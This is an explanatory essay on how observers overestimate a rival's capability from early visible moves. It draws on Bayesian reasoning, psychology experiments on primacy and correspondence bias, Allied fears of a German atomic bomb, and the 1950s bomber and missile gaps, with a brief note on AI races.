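# Overestimating a Rival's AI Capability from Its Early Moves

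## How an early move can mislead observers about a rival's ability

States and companies that compete over a technology can rarely inspect each other's laboratories, so they judge each other largely by visible moves, such as tests, launches, plans, demonstrations and releases. For example, a government may publish a plan to lead the world in artificial intelligence, or a company may release a model that performs better than outsiders expected. But competitors usually want to know a rival's underlying capability, meaning what it can do repeatedly, at scale and on tasks it did not choose.

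A visible move doesn't reliably show how capable an actor is, because actors prepare for some steps and neglect others. Suppose one laboratory started building a device ten years ago and took eight years, while another started three years ago and will take four. The slower laboratory finished two years ago, and the faster one will finish next year. An observer who saw only the finishing dates would think the slower laboratory was more capable.

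Preparation asymmetry is a difference in how long or how specifically two actors have prepared for the same visible step, which observers can mistake for a difference in ability. It is one possible source of misjudgement rather than a settled theory of how states misjudge each other, and there is no established literature under that name. Support for it therefore has to come from elementary probability, experiments on how people judge ability, and the history of nuclear weapons, missiles, computers and AI. A government that underestimates a rival may find itself unprepared, while an AI developer that overestimates one may hurry and neglect safety.

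### Four things an observer can get wrong

An observer can be mistaken about a rival's present capability, its rate of progress, its ability to produce at scale, or its intentions. People often treat these as the same thing, but an estimate can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

Present capability is what the rival can do today. A rehearsed demonstration is good evidence that the rival can do the demonstrated task under the same conditions, but much weaker evidence that it can do similar tasks. If a company's model solves a well-known set of mathematics problems, the model may be good at mathematics in general, or the company may have trained it heavily on problems of exactly that kind.

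Observers often misjudge a rival's rate of progress because they infer it from a single date. When a rival takes a step two years sooner than expected, it may be working faster than anyone thought, or it may have started earlier. Both explanations fit the date equally well, but they lead to very different forecasts. Several dated observations of the same rival help distinguish them by showing how quickly it moves from one step to the next.

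One working rocket, chip or aircraft shows that a design works, but the rival may still be unable to build it reliably or in large numbers. The 1957 launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket, but it was very poor evidence of how many missiles were ready to fire.

Intention is the hardest of the four to infer from a move, since a government may stage a launch to win prestige, deter an enemy, satisfy a ministry at home or prepare for war. A published plan, by contrast, is direct evidence of what a government says it wants, but observers can easily mistake it for evidence of what the government can do.

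### What a single move is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, quantifies the role of preparation. The observer needs three numbers: how likely it seemed before the move that the rival was strong (the prior), how likely a strong rival would be to make the move, and how likely a weak one would be. The result is the posterior, the probability that the rival is strong given that it made the move.

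Take an observer who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the rival is strong. A strong rival would make the move with probability 0.9. A weak rival that had prepared for exactly this step would make it with probability 0.6. It helps to imagine 100 such rivals. Twenty are strong, and 18 of those make the move. Eighty are weak but prepared, and 48 of those make it too. The observer therefore sees 66 moves, of which 18 come from strong rivals:

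(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

Suppose another observer forgets about preparation and assumes that a weak rival would manage the step only one time in ten. Then just 8 of the 80 weak rivals make the move, and the calculation gives 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%. Both observers saw the same event and applied the same rule correctly. They reached 27% and 69% only because they assumed different chances that a weak rival could make the move.

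Each observer's estimate shifts according to the ratio of the two likelihoods. The careful observer thinks a strong rival is 1.5 times as likely as a weak one to make the move (0.9 against 0.6), while the careless observer thinks it is nine times as likely. The gap between their estimates widens if the rival makes another move of the same kind, equally well prepared and otherwise independent. The careful observer then puts the probability that the rival is strong at 36%, and the careless one puts it at 95%.

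An observer who does not know whether the rival prepared can average over the two possibilities. If preparation is as likely as not, a weak rival's chance of making the move is the average of 0.6 and 0.1, or 0.35, and the posterior probability that the rival is strong is 39%. It is better still to see the rival attempt a task it did not choose. If a weak rival would succeed at such a task one time in ten and a strong one nine times in ten, success would raise the careful observer's estimate from 27% to 77%, and failure would lower it to 4%.

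In the original example, the move still raises the probability from 20% to 27%, so an observer who ignored it would also be making a mistake. Long and specific preparation can be a sign of strength, since it takes money, people and organisation. In that case, the prior of 20% was too low.

### Early success and judged ability

Psychologists have studied whether people make the careless observer's mistake, but only by having individuals judge other individuals, often students or strangers doing short tasks. None of the experiments had an intelligence agency judge a state, and no laboratory reproduces an agency's secret sources, formal dissents and budget fights. The experiments can show that people have this tendency, but finding out how far it persists inside an institution requires historical evidence.

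In the standard experiment on early success, from 1968, the social psychologist Edward Jones and four colleagues had participants watch a person work through an intelligence test. According to the Bonn Institute, a German journalism organisation, the person always answered half of the items correctly, but the correct answers came mostly at the start, mostly towards the end, or at random. Participants thought the person considerably more intelligent after a good start. Psychologists call this a primacy effect, meaning that people give early information more weight than they should.

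Later researchers mostly found the same thing. Smith (2009), in *Order effects in assessments of sporting ability*, lists three replications with intelligence problems between 1979 and 1982, and an earlier study in which the order of results swayed tutors' views of their students. Smith also describes a 2007 experiment in which football players and coaches watched eight clips of a player passing the ball. The half who saw the good passes first rated the player higher than the half who saw them last, regardless of their own experience.

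Smith's own experiments, with ultimate frisbee players as judges, help show when the effect appears. Players who gave one rating at the end favoured the athlete who started well, but those who gave a rating after every piece of footage did not. Smith also tested a group that paused without rating, and found that the ratings, rather than the pauses, prevented the effect. Neither experience nor being held accountable for their verdicts protected judges from it. When judges gave a single final rating, the effect appeared only among those who scored high on motivation to think, which is evidence against attributing it simply to laziness.

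A strong start does not always make someone seem more able. *Inferring abilities after influencing performance* (Aronson and Jones, 1992) reports two experiments in which participants gave someone clues to anagrams. Those trying to raise the person's score were more impressed by someone who started well and faded, while those trying to raise the person's ability thought someone who improved was more intelligent. Bystanders favoured the person who started well, whichever kind of helper they watched. When Smith gave judges another task halfway through the footage, the later clips counted for more. In another experiment, 115 people looked at a graph of a student's results, and the second half of the record influenced them much more than the first. This may be because the graph showed the whole record at once, whereas observers of a foreign weapons or AI programme usually learn of its successes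 and failures one at a time, months or years apart.

### Judging someone who chose the test

Jones's experiment varied when success came. An experiment that Lee Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz published in 1977 is a better match for preparation asymmetry, because one person sets the test and another takes it. *The Correspondence Bias* (Russell, 1992) describes the procedure. The experimenters randomly assigned the university students in each pair to be questioner or contestant in a general-knowledge quiz. The questioner wrote ten challenging questions from their own knowledge, and the contestant answered an average of four correctly. Both students and observers then rated each student's general knowledge against that of their peers. Contestants rated themselves well below average and their questioners well above it. Observers rated the contestants as average and the questioners as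 exceptional. The questioners, who knew how much the role had helped them, rated both people as average.

Ross and colleagues took this as a case of the correspondence bias, also known as the fundamental attribution error: the tendency to explain what people do by their personal qualities and to give too little weight to circumstances. Russell doubted that the bias was as robust as textbooks suggested, and tested it with 100 students who watched a video of the quiz. The questions were identical in every version. Half of the students heard that the questioner had written them and half that the experimenter had supplied them, and the contestant got either four or six right. The 81 students who rated both women on a scale from 0 to 100 gave these averages:

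| Who had written the questions, as viewers understood it | Correct answers | Questioner | Contestant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The questioner | 4 | 66.7 | 45.2 | 21.5 |
| The questioner | 6 | 75.2 | 61.0 | 14.2 |
| The experimenter | 4 | 49.6 | 37.1 | 12.5 |
| The experimenter | 6 | 54.7 | 55.5 | −0.8 |

Once viewers knew that someone else had written the questions, they rated the questioner at about average. A 12.5-point gap remained in one of those versions because the contestant, with four correct answers out of ten, looked weak. The groups were small, with 14 to 24 students each, but the pattern is what one would expect if people respond to information about who set the test.

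Knowing about the questioner's advantage did not always keep students from overestimating her. Among the 50 students who believed she had written the questions, 23 told Russell that the quiz was no use for judging her. Some of them said that most people could think up ten hard questions from their own knowledge. Those in this group who rated her still gave her an average of 59 in the four-answer version and 71 in the six-answer version.

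The timing of an explanation seems to matter too. Russell cites a 1985 experiment by Davies in which participants showed no bias if they learned before the quiz that someone else had supplied the questioner's questions. Participants who learned this only afterwards still favoured the questioner, though by less. Hui and Ip found in 1989 that discrediting the questions afterwards changed nothing, but news that the contestant had beaten the questioner in a later written quiz reduced the gap. If the same holds for rival states, explaining how a move was prepared will help less after observers are alarmed than before, and a new test that favours neither side may help more than the explanation.

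The observers in the 1977 study had some reason to think the questioner was knowledgeable if the questions were hard and the questioner knew all the answers. They saw only one pair, and nobody had told them how an average contestant would have done. A 1981 extension by Sumpton and Gregson, which Russell also reviews, found the usual gap in ratings of general knowledge but almost identical ratings on subjects the quiz had not covered, so observers did not think the questioner knew more about everything. *Successes of the Intuitive Psychologist*, by Walker, Christenfeld and Vul, found across five studies that observers took the questioner's advantage into account and estimated its size surprisingly well.

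### Professionals who knew how easy the task was

A fairer test would give people the missing information and see whether they use it. Swift, Moore and colleagues did this in three experiments in *Inflated Applicants* (2013), then looked at real decisions.

In the first experiment, 23 admissions staff at a selective US university assessed nine fictional applicants to a business school. They saw each applicant's grade average and the average at the applicant's college, and were told that the colleges were similar in quality and selectivity. A high average at a college with generous grading therefore meant no more than a lower one at a college with strict grading. The staff nonetheless admitted 72% of the applicants from the most generous colleges and 12% of those from the strictest. Applicants who were below average at a generous college were admitted slightly more often (30%) than those above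 average at a strict one (26%).

In the second experiment, 129 executives with an average of 18 years of work experience rated airport managers for promotion. Historically, about 85% of flights had left on time at easy airports and about 70% at difficult ones. The executives gave managers at easy airports higher ratings for the same improvement or decline, though they discounted most of the advantage. The 15-percentage-point difference in historical punctuality raised ratings by about half a point on a seven-point scale, while a difference of five percentage points due to the manager changed ratings by well over a full point.

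The third experiment ruled out two other explanations for the grades and punctuality results: that generous colleges might really be better, and that 85% might be harder to improve on than 70%. After exclusions, 156 online participants each picked three of six contestants to bet on in a weight-guessing game. They knew that the researchers had counted earlier guesses as correct only within 4 pounds for three randomly chosen contestants, but within 30 pounds for the other three. They could also see every guess beside the true weight. Even so, 82% of participants picked more contestants from the leniently marked group than from the strictly marked one. The mistake made little difference to their results, since their picks got 3.56 answers out of ten right in the next round, against 3.67 for the three most accurate guessers.

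To study real decisions, Swift and colleagues obtained records of 56,796 applicants to four US business schools, and their main analysis covered about 17,500 of them. After controls for test scores, work experience and college reputation, an applicant whose college's average grade was 0.17 points higher was 31% more likely to move up a step, from rejection to the waiting list or from the waiting list to admission. The records are weaker evidence than the experiments because admissions offices may not have known the averages, and generous grading may accompany some real merit that the controls missed.

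One of the paper's authors is Francesca Gino. In *Data Falsificada (Part 2)*, part of a series on the blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) presented evidence of fraud in other papers she had co-written. Don Moore states on Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's collaborators report where their data came from, that she took no part in collecting the data for any of the four studies. The other two co-authors gave no information.

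### When an early move is good evidence

Some psychologists think research on the correspondence bias holds people to the wrong standard. In a 1967 experiment, students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro and inferred that the writer believed it, even after hearing that an instructor had assigned the position. Researchers long treated this inference as an error. *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"* (Walker, Smith and Vul, 2022) argues that it would be an error only if the instruction left the writer no choice. When another researcher told students to write in favour of an unpopular school policy, fewer than 70% complied. An assigned essay is therefore weak evidence of the writer's belief, and a reasonable reader should still give it a little weight.

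How much it should move them depends on the pressure. Walker, Smith and Vul (2015), in *The "Fundamental Attribution Error" is rational in an uncertain world*, work this out for a museum visitor who puts money in a donation box. They add the visitor's generosity, d, to the pressure of the situation, s, and turn the sum into a probability of giving:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + d))

An average visitor (d = 0) under no pressure (s = 0) donates with probability one half. An observer who sees a donation made under no pressure should raise the estimate of d from 0 to 0.39. The estimate should rise only to 0.08 if a guard was pressing the visitor hard to give (s = 3), but to 0.75 if the visitor gave despite being short of money (s = −3).

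Preparation can play the same role as the guard. Observers should raise their opinion of a rival only slightly if it took a step after years of work on that step alone, because the situation was in its favour. They should raise it much more if the rival took the same step with little preparation, poor equipment or a late start, and dismissing that success as a stunt would underestimate the rival. The participants' judgments in the weight-guessing experiment are harder to defend on these grounds, because they knew that the marking was random and had the raw guesses in front of them. Intelligence analysts seldom have such good information and must estimate s as well as d, often from the same few events.

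## The German atomic bomb that Allied scientists feared, 1939–1945

At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom. Fission releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction. Physicists in several countries soon realised that a chain reaction might be used in a power plant or a bomb. Germany started a war in Europe about nine months after the discovery, and many scientists in Britain and the United States feared that the Germans would build an atomic bomb first.

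Some of the most worried scientists were refugees. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, the year he fled Germany. He gave his patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it from Hitler. Daniel Ellsberg, a former US nuclear war planner, told this story to The Real News Network. In 1939 Szilard drafted a letter for Albert Einstein to send to President Franklin Roosevelt, warning that Germany might build an atomic bomb.

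### What the scientists saw and what they inferred

Einstein (1939) wrote to Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He suggested this was because the son of a senior German official, von Weizsäcker, worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments on uranium. Einstein was inferring that the government had learned from its physicists why uranium mattered.

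He was right that Germany was interested. In April 1939 the physics head of the Reich Research Council, a state science body, convened scientists to explore the new source of energy. The army took over this "Uranium Club" when war broke out, according to *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026). But a government might keep its uranium for either reactors or bombs.

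Heavy water was another sign. It contains a heavier form of hydrogen and slows neutrons, which helps them split uranium in a reactor. The only large plant that made it was in Norway, which Germany occupied in 1940. According to HistoryNet, the Germans quickly rebuilt the plant after Allied commandos and bombers damaged it. The rebuilding was alarming because a reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. But the German army had chosen heavy water because measurements ruled out the graphite available in Germany. The navy, the only service to show interest in the project, wanted reactors to propel ships.

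A country exploring reactors was about as likely as one building a bomb to impose an embargo, set up a research group and seek heavy water, so by Bayes' rule these moves were weak evidence of which Germany was doing. The fear rested mostly on what scientists already believed about German physics and about Hitler. Ellsberg told The Real News Network that it was based on a plausible assumption rather than intelligence. According to the Nuclear Museum, many people thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead.

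The physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls reasoned in the same way in Birmingham in March 1940, when they wrote the first sound outline of a uranium bomb. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) admitted that they had no information that anyone else had thought of it, but they found it "quite conceivable" that Germany was developing the weapon, because the theoretical data were public. In a passage that the Nuclear Museum reproduces, they added that a plant to separate the rare form of uranium a bomb needs might be too small to attract attention. If so, failing to find a plant would not show that Germany had none. In fact, one of the American separation plants became one of the largest buildings in the world.

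Otto Hahn, Lise Meitner and Fritz Strassmann were already publishing research on what neutrons do to uranium in 1937. That work prepared their Berlin laboratory to discover fission, but it didn't prepare Germany to build reactors or produce plutonium. The first traces of plutonium had to come from cyclotrons, a type of particle accelerator. Of the 14 cyclotrons running in 1939, nine were in the United States and none was in Germany.

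### What Germany had

In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, the German leadership ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time to affect the war. The army reviewed the uranium project in February 1942 and handed it back to the Reich Research Council. In June the armaments minister, Albert Speer, concluded that pursuing a bomb was futile and backed the V-2 rocket instead. The United States formally set up its own bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, two months later.

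Popp and colleagues put the German project's wartime budget at about 10 million marks, while the Manhattan Project cost about 2 billion dollars. They estimate that 2 billion marks was about as large a share of the German economy as 2 billion dollars was of the American one, so the United States spent about 200 times as much relative to the size of its economy. Electricity alone for one American separation plant cost nearly 8 million dollars. The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944, while the German project remained a small academic one.

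| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor experiments, mid-1942 | 140 kg of heavy water with 570 kg of uranium | 32,000 kg of graphite, with an unrecorded amount of uranium |
| Uranium metal | About 13,700 kg produced during the whole war | Over 100,000 kg in one reactor by late 1943 |
| Heavy water in a reactor | About 1,400 kg in the last experiment, spring 1945 | About 6,300 kg in a working reactor, May 1944 |
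| Reactors that had sustained a chain reaction by spring 1945 | None | Several, including three large plutonium producers |

Germany and the United States looked close in mid-1942, when experiments in Leipzig and Chicago both produced more neutrons than the experimenters put in. An observer who compared only those results would have missed how much larger the American effort was. By December the physicist Enrico Fermi had over 350,000 kg of graphite in Chicago for the first self-sustaining reactor.

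Germany also lacked a theory of the bomb. Popp and colleagues argue that this mattered most, because without an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum no official had a basis for committing large resources. In its February 1942 report, the army praised plutonium as an explosive, but the technical chapters described no work on it. They also left out the fission of the rare form of uranium by fast neutrons, which is how a uranium bomb works.

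Mark Walker, the leading historian of the project, thinks the scientists worked as hard as they could with the materials they had. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* summarises his view that Germany had no Manhattan Project because its officials and scientists thought a bomb would come too late for a war they expected to win quickly. Popp and colleagues reply that the scientists never really tried. Both sides agree that Germany made no industrial effort to build a bomb.

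In August 1945 the British were holding ten leading German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and secretly recording them. After they heard about the bombing of Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg, the German nuclear project's leading theorist, suggested that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) quotes the exchange but cautions against reading too much into it, since the German scientists had shared little of what they knew with one another.

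Popp and colleagues also conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb even if it had tried. They think it might have had a few plutonium bombs ready in 1944 if a well-organised programme had begun by about mid-1940, but they consider this very unlikely. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, also thought plutonium was Germany's best route, and worried that the Nazis would use forced labour and ignore safety precautions to work faster.

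### How the estimate changed

Some of the best early evidence was in scientific journals. German physicists published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many of them by people whom a bomb project would have needed. Peierls went through the German literature for the first few years of the war and was reassured to see no sign of a crash programme. In August 1942, he and his colleague Klaus Fuchs reported finding mostly minor papers. Soviet scientists drew a similar conclusion from a book on cosmic rays that Heisenberg published.

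Germany might have been publishing such papers to mislead the Allies. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, examined a newly published German paper on uranium that suggested its authors were far behind. He warned a Manhattan Project security officer that they might be feigning ignorance. Popp and colleagues grant that no prudent intelligence officer would have treated the papers as proof.

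By the summer of 1942, British intelligence had also learned from a senior Norwegian at the heavy-water plant that its shipments went to only two addresses, a physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular history, treats this as confirmation that the German work was still experimental, and regrets that Britain did not share it with the United States. The report was good evidence of the project's size at the time, but not of its future. Fermi's work was also still experimental that summer, and the United States was about to spend billions of dollars on its own bomb project.

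According to The New York Review of Books, the United States began a systematic search only in the autumn of 1943, when Groves created the Alsos Mission. The unit followed the Allied armies to find German scientists and their papers. Clues in France and the Netherlands led the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, its scientific head, to the university at Strasbourg, where his team arrived in November 1944. The German scientists there wouldn't talk, but they had left many papers. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* reports that Goudsmit concluded that month that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one "in a reasonable time."

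Alsos later collected some 400 secret German reports and found no trace of even a preliminary stage of bomb development. US officials were less successful in assessing the next rival, the Soviet Union. Houghton notes in a University of Maryland dissertation that they expected the first Soviet bomb no earlier than 1953, almost four years too late.

### Why the work continued

By 1944 the Manhattan Project had cost so much that Popp and colleagues think stopping was out of the question. The war with Japan was another reason to continue. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 memoir, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat recalls Groves saying over dinner at Los Alamos in March 1944 that the real aim of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

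Rotblat had joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. The American effort was taking so long that he came to doubt Germany could finish first. This was a useful inference, because the project had shown how much industry a bomb required. But in an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he kept working because the Germans might still find a shortcut. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that Germany had abandoned its own project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren's *Retrospective* describes him as the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed.

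The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat refuted it by showing that the dates were wrong, but the chief still insisted that he not tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Ellsberg says officials threatened Rotblat with deportation and possible prosecution if he talked. In his own account, Rotblat mentions no such threat, only an agreement to say he was worried about his wife in Poland.

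Rotblat also describes why others stayed. Most often, they said they were curious whether the theory was right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In July 1942, the physicist Edward Teller and his colleagues met in Berkeley to discuss atomic and hydrogen bombs, and they considered a much larger danger. The heat of an explosion might fuse nuclei in the air or sea, and if the reaction spread, it would end life on Earth. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski among the physicists present. Bethe thought from the start that ignition was impossible, but Ellsberg says almost no one else was so sure.

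The physicists compared how fast fusing nitrogen would release energy with how fast the hot air would lose it. Air is mostly nitrogen, so a reaction could spread only if the energy was released faster than it was lost. Electrons in very hot air radiate energy, and most of that radiation escapes because air is so transparent. Konopinski and Teller assumed that nitrogen would react far more readily than was realistic, and still found that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but only bombs far larger than any then planned could heat the air that much.

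Their surviving written version dates from August 1946, a year after the first test, and may differ from the wartime calculations. Even then, they wanted further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

Accounts differ sharply on how worried people were at Trinity, the first atomic test. Ellsberg said in an interview that Fermi put the chance that the calculations had missed some effect at about 10%, and went ahead anyway. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* describes the bets Fermi offered that night as a joke, and reports that physicists already knew the bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. Ellsberg gave no source for the 10%, so it is weak evidence that Fermi knowingly took such a risk.

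Ellsberg contrasts the Americans with Hitler. Speer wrote in his memoirs that Hitler disliked the idea of turning the Earth into "a glowing star", and Ellsberg thinks this helped persuade Hitler not to pursue a bomb. But the likely delay and the shortage of materials and workers were enough reason not to pursue one.

### Whether the race made people accept risks

Ellsberg argues more broadly that belief in a German lead overrode almost all moral considerations. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, has also used the Manhattan Project as a warning about mistaken races. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) argues that the American rush to build a bomb made nuclear weapons arrive sooner, and that without it the Soviet Union could not have stolen American secrets and built its own bomb so quickly.

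The ignition question gives this claim little support. Scientists began studying the danger as soon as someone raised it, in the middle of the war and three years before the Trinity test. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago work, later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. The test took place on 16 July 1945, more than two months after Germany surrendered. Ellsberg himself stresses this and points out that the Americans could have developed a bomb without testing it.

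There is better evidence that the race delayed discussion of what the bomb would do to the world. According to Ellsberg, the first group to consider this seriously was a committee led by the physicist James Franck, which met after Germany's defeat. Its members warned that using the bomb against Japan would start an arms race with the Soviet Union. Ellsberg believes scientists would have begun this discussion six months earlier if Rotblat had told them what he knew. That may be too hopeful, since Rotblat's colleagues gave him motives that mostly had nothing to do with Germany, and they kept working after Germany surrendered.

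The case for starting the Allied bomb project is much stronger than the case for continuing it unchanged. In 1942 no one in Britain or the United States could rule out a German programme, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. The Americans needed three years to get from the formal start of their project to the first test, so if they had waited for proof of a German one, they might have been years too late. Even a small chance that Hitler would be the only leader with atomic bombs could justify a large effort. Preston (2017), in a Columbia student thesis, attributes the Allied effort to this uncertainty and fear of the worst case.

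The critics largely accept this. Ellsberg calls the scientists' reaction understandable, and the Bulletin article describes them as "surely right" to lead the sprint in 1942, given how little they knew. But the United States did little to find out more, which is harder to defend. Groves set up Alsos more than a year after the project began, and the Americans probably never systematically studied the German journals that had reassured Peierls.

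## The bomber gap and the missile gap, 1955–1961

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, American officials had to judge how many such bombs it could deliver to the United States. The answer depended at first on long-range bombers, and from the late 1950s increasingly on intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The US intelligence agencies recorded their joint judgments, and any dissents, in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs). The agencies badly overestimated the Soviet bomber force and then the missile force, each time after the Soviet Union had shown off a real weapon.

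### An air display in Moscow

On 13 July 1955, American air attachés watched the annual Aviation Day display in Moscow and counted 28 Bisons, new Soviet bombers that might be able to reach the United States. In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap, the journalist Fred Kaplan explains how Air Force intelligence interpreted the count. Its analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice as many Bisons as it flew. They knew the size of the Bison factory from captured German aerial photographs, and they assumed that it ran two shifts, that its workers would get faster with practice, and that a second factory would open. In 1956, US intelligence agencies concluded that within four or five years the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to attack the United States.

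American targeting studies also suggested a figure of about 500, the number of bombers the Soviets would need to hit the targets that American analysts expected them to attack. The agreement made 500 look better supported than it was, because the targeting studies were based on a guess about Soviet aims, not on how many aircraft existed.

CIA economists found the flaw by studying the tail numbers in the attachés' photographs. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was apparently making Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. If so, the Soviets may have flown every Bison they had in 1955. Some analysts later speculated that the same aircraft had flown past twice, but nobody has confirmed this.

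The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960) estimated that the Soviet Union had 135 heavy bombers in mid-1960, counting Bisons and all other types. The agencies had much better information about bombers than about missiles.

### The first ICBM and Sputnik

The Soviet Union announced on 26 August 1957 that it had tested an ICBM. American analysts believed that the missile had flown from Tyuratam, a test range in Kazakhstan, towards the Kamchatka Peninsula on the Pacific coast. On 4 October the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, by Ryan and Keeley, describes it as a sphere slightly larger than a basketball, planned as part of the Soviet contribution to an international year of geophysical research. The launch shocked the American public.

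Many people wondered how the Soviet Union had got so far ahead. It had begun a large rocket programme soon after the Second World War, with captured German equipment and about 400 German scientists and technicians. Its engineers worked up from the V-2 to missiles with ranges of 700 to 1,000 nautical miles, and then to the ICBM. The test and the satellite therefore came after about a decade of preparation.

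Observers also saw more American failures than Soviet ones, because American launch failures were well publicised while the Soviet Union hid its own. Even the CIA, which could detect Soviet missiles failing in flight (about one in five), did not know how many had failed before launch.

US analysts were right to take the test seriously, but their first revision made their forecast less accurate. The agencies had expected the Soviet Union to have its first usable ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, but changed that forecast to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA briefing *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*. The first Soviet ICBM went on duty in January 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

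### From ten missiles to five hundred

In December 1957 the agencies predicted in the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) that the Soviet Union would begin with up to ten prototype ICBMs. It could probably have 100 ICBMs about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten.

Nothing in the tests supported the figure of 500 ICBMs. The agencies repeated the figures in the CIA's August 1958 *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, and explained in a footnote that they had chosen 100 and 500 arbitrarily to give some measure of Soviet capacity. They admitted that they had no direct evidence of preparations for producing or deploying ICBMs. Kaplan thinks that Air Force intelligence had taken its old figure of 500 bombers and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs".

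The figure of 500 was close to a worst-case estimate, which judges the most a rival could do rather than what it will probably do. Greg Thielmann argues in the Arms Control Association's account that the idea of a missile gap came mostly from comparing such figures with the number of missiles the United States planned to deploy. In 1958, the United States planned to have 24 Atlas ICBMs ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961.

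Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair, the maker of the Atlas missile, noticed that the forecast did not fit the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. In August 1958 he and Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat with presidential ambitions, met Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA. Dulles told them that the Soviets had tested only six ICBMs. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was reliable, so six tests could not lead to 100 working missiles by 1959 or 1960. Lanphier believed that the CIA was missing tests. An interagency committee looked for missing tests, found none, and suggested that his Air Force sources had been counting shorter-range missiles. Over the next several months, Dulles and his staff reluctantly concluded that the forecast was wrong.

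The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged Americans to believe in the missile gap. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs. He also boasted that its factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, he replied that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. In a June 1959 paper, CIA analysts accepted that mass production had begun. Two years later, despite intensive efforts, they still could not identify the factory.

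### The agencies disagree

In August 1959 a panel of outside experts gave Dulles a reason to lower the forecast. The Soviets had carried out ten ICBM tests by November 1958, and the panel had expected 20 to 30 more by the following July, but by late August there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace, whereas the 1957 estimate had raised the possibility of a crash programme. But because the tests continued, it did not doubt that the Soviets would deploy the missile, and it thought 400 to 500 might be ready by late 1962.

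The agencies issued their next major estimate on 9 February 1960. They now tried to estimate how many missiles the Soviets would probably have on launchers, since stored missiles were not an immediate threat. They expected 140 to 200 in mid-1961, with the lower figure tied to the output of one factory and the higher to the output of two. As with the Bisons, they based their estimate partly on what they thought the Soviet Union wanted, calculating how many missiles its planners would need to destroy American bomber bases.

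The head of Air Force intelligence dissented because he thought the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority". In an advance copy of the 1960 estimate, he projected 640 missiles on launchers by mid-1963 and 880 a year later. The Army and Navy expected about 140 in mid-1961, at the bottom of the agreed range.

Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress in January 1960 that the agencies were now judging what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. Senators suspected that the Eisenhower administration had changed the method to make the gap disappear, and they questioned Dulles until late in the afternoon.

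Soon afterwards, analysts from several agencies reviewed the Air Force's evidence for Soviet launch sites. By April 1960 they had examined about 95 places and concluded that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational ICBM site. They classed four other places as possible sites and none as probable. A National Security Agency analyst who served in a follow-up group described the review in the agency's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* (1981).

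The agencies still disagreed after this finding. They acknowledged in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, issued in August 1960, that they could not positively identify any operational site away from the test ranges. Yet they outlined three possible Soviet programmes, which would produce 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The Army and Navy favoured the lowest figure, Dulles the middle one and the Air Force the highest. The Army argued that the absence of identified sites was a good reason to lower the estimate, and objected that its colleagues were treating it as insufficient evidence.

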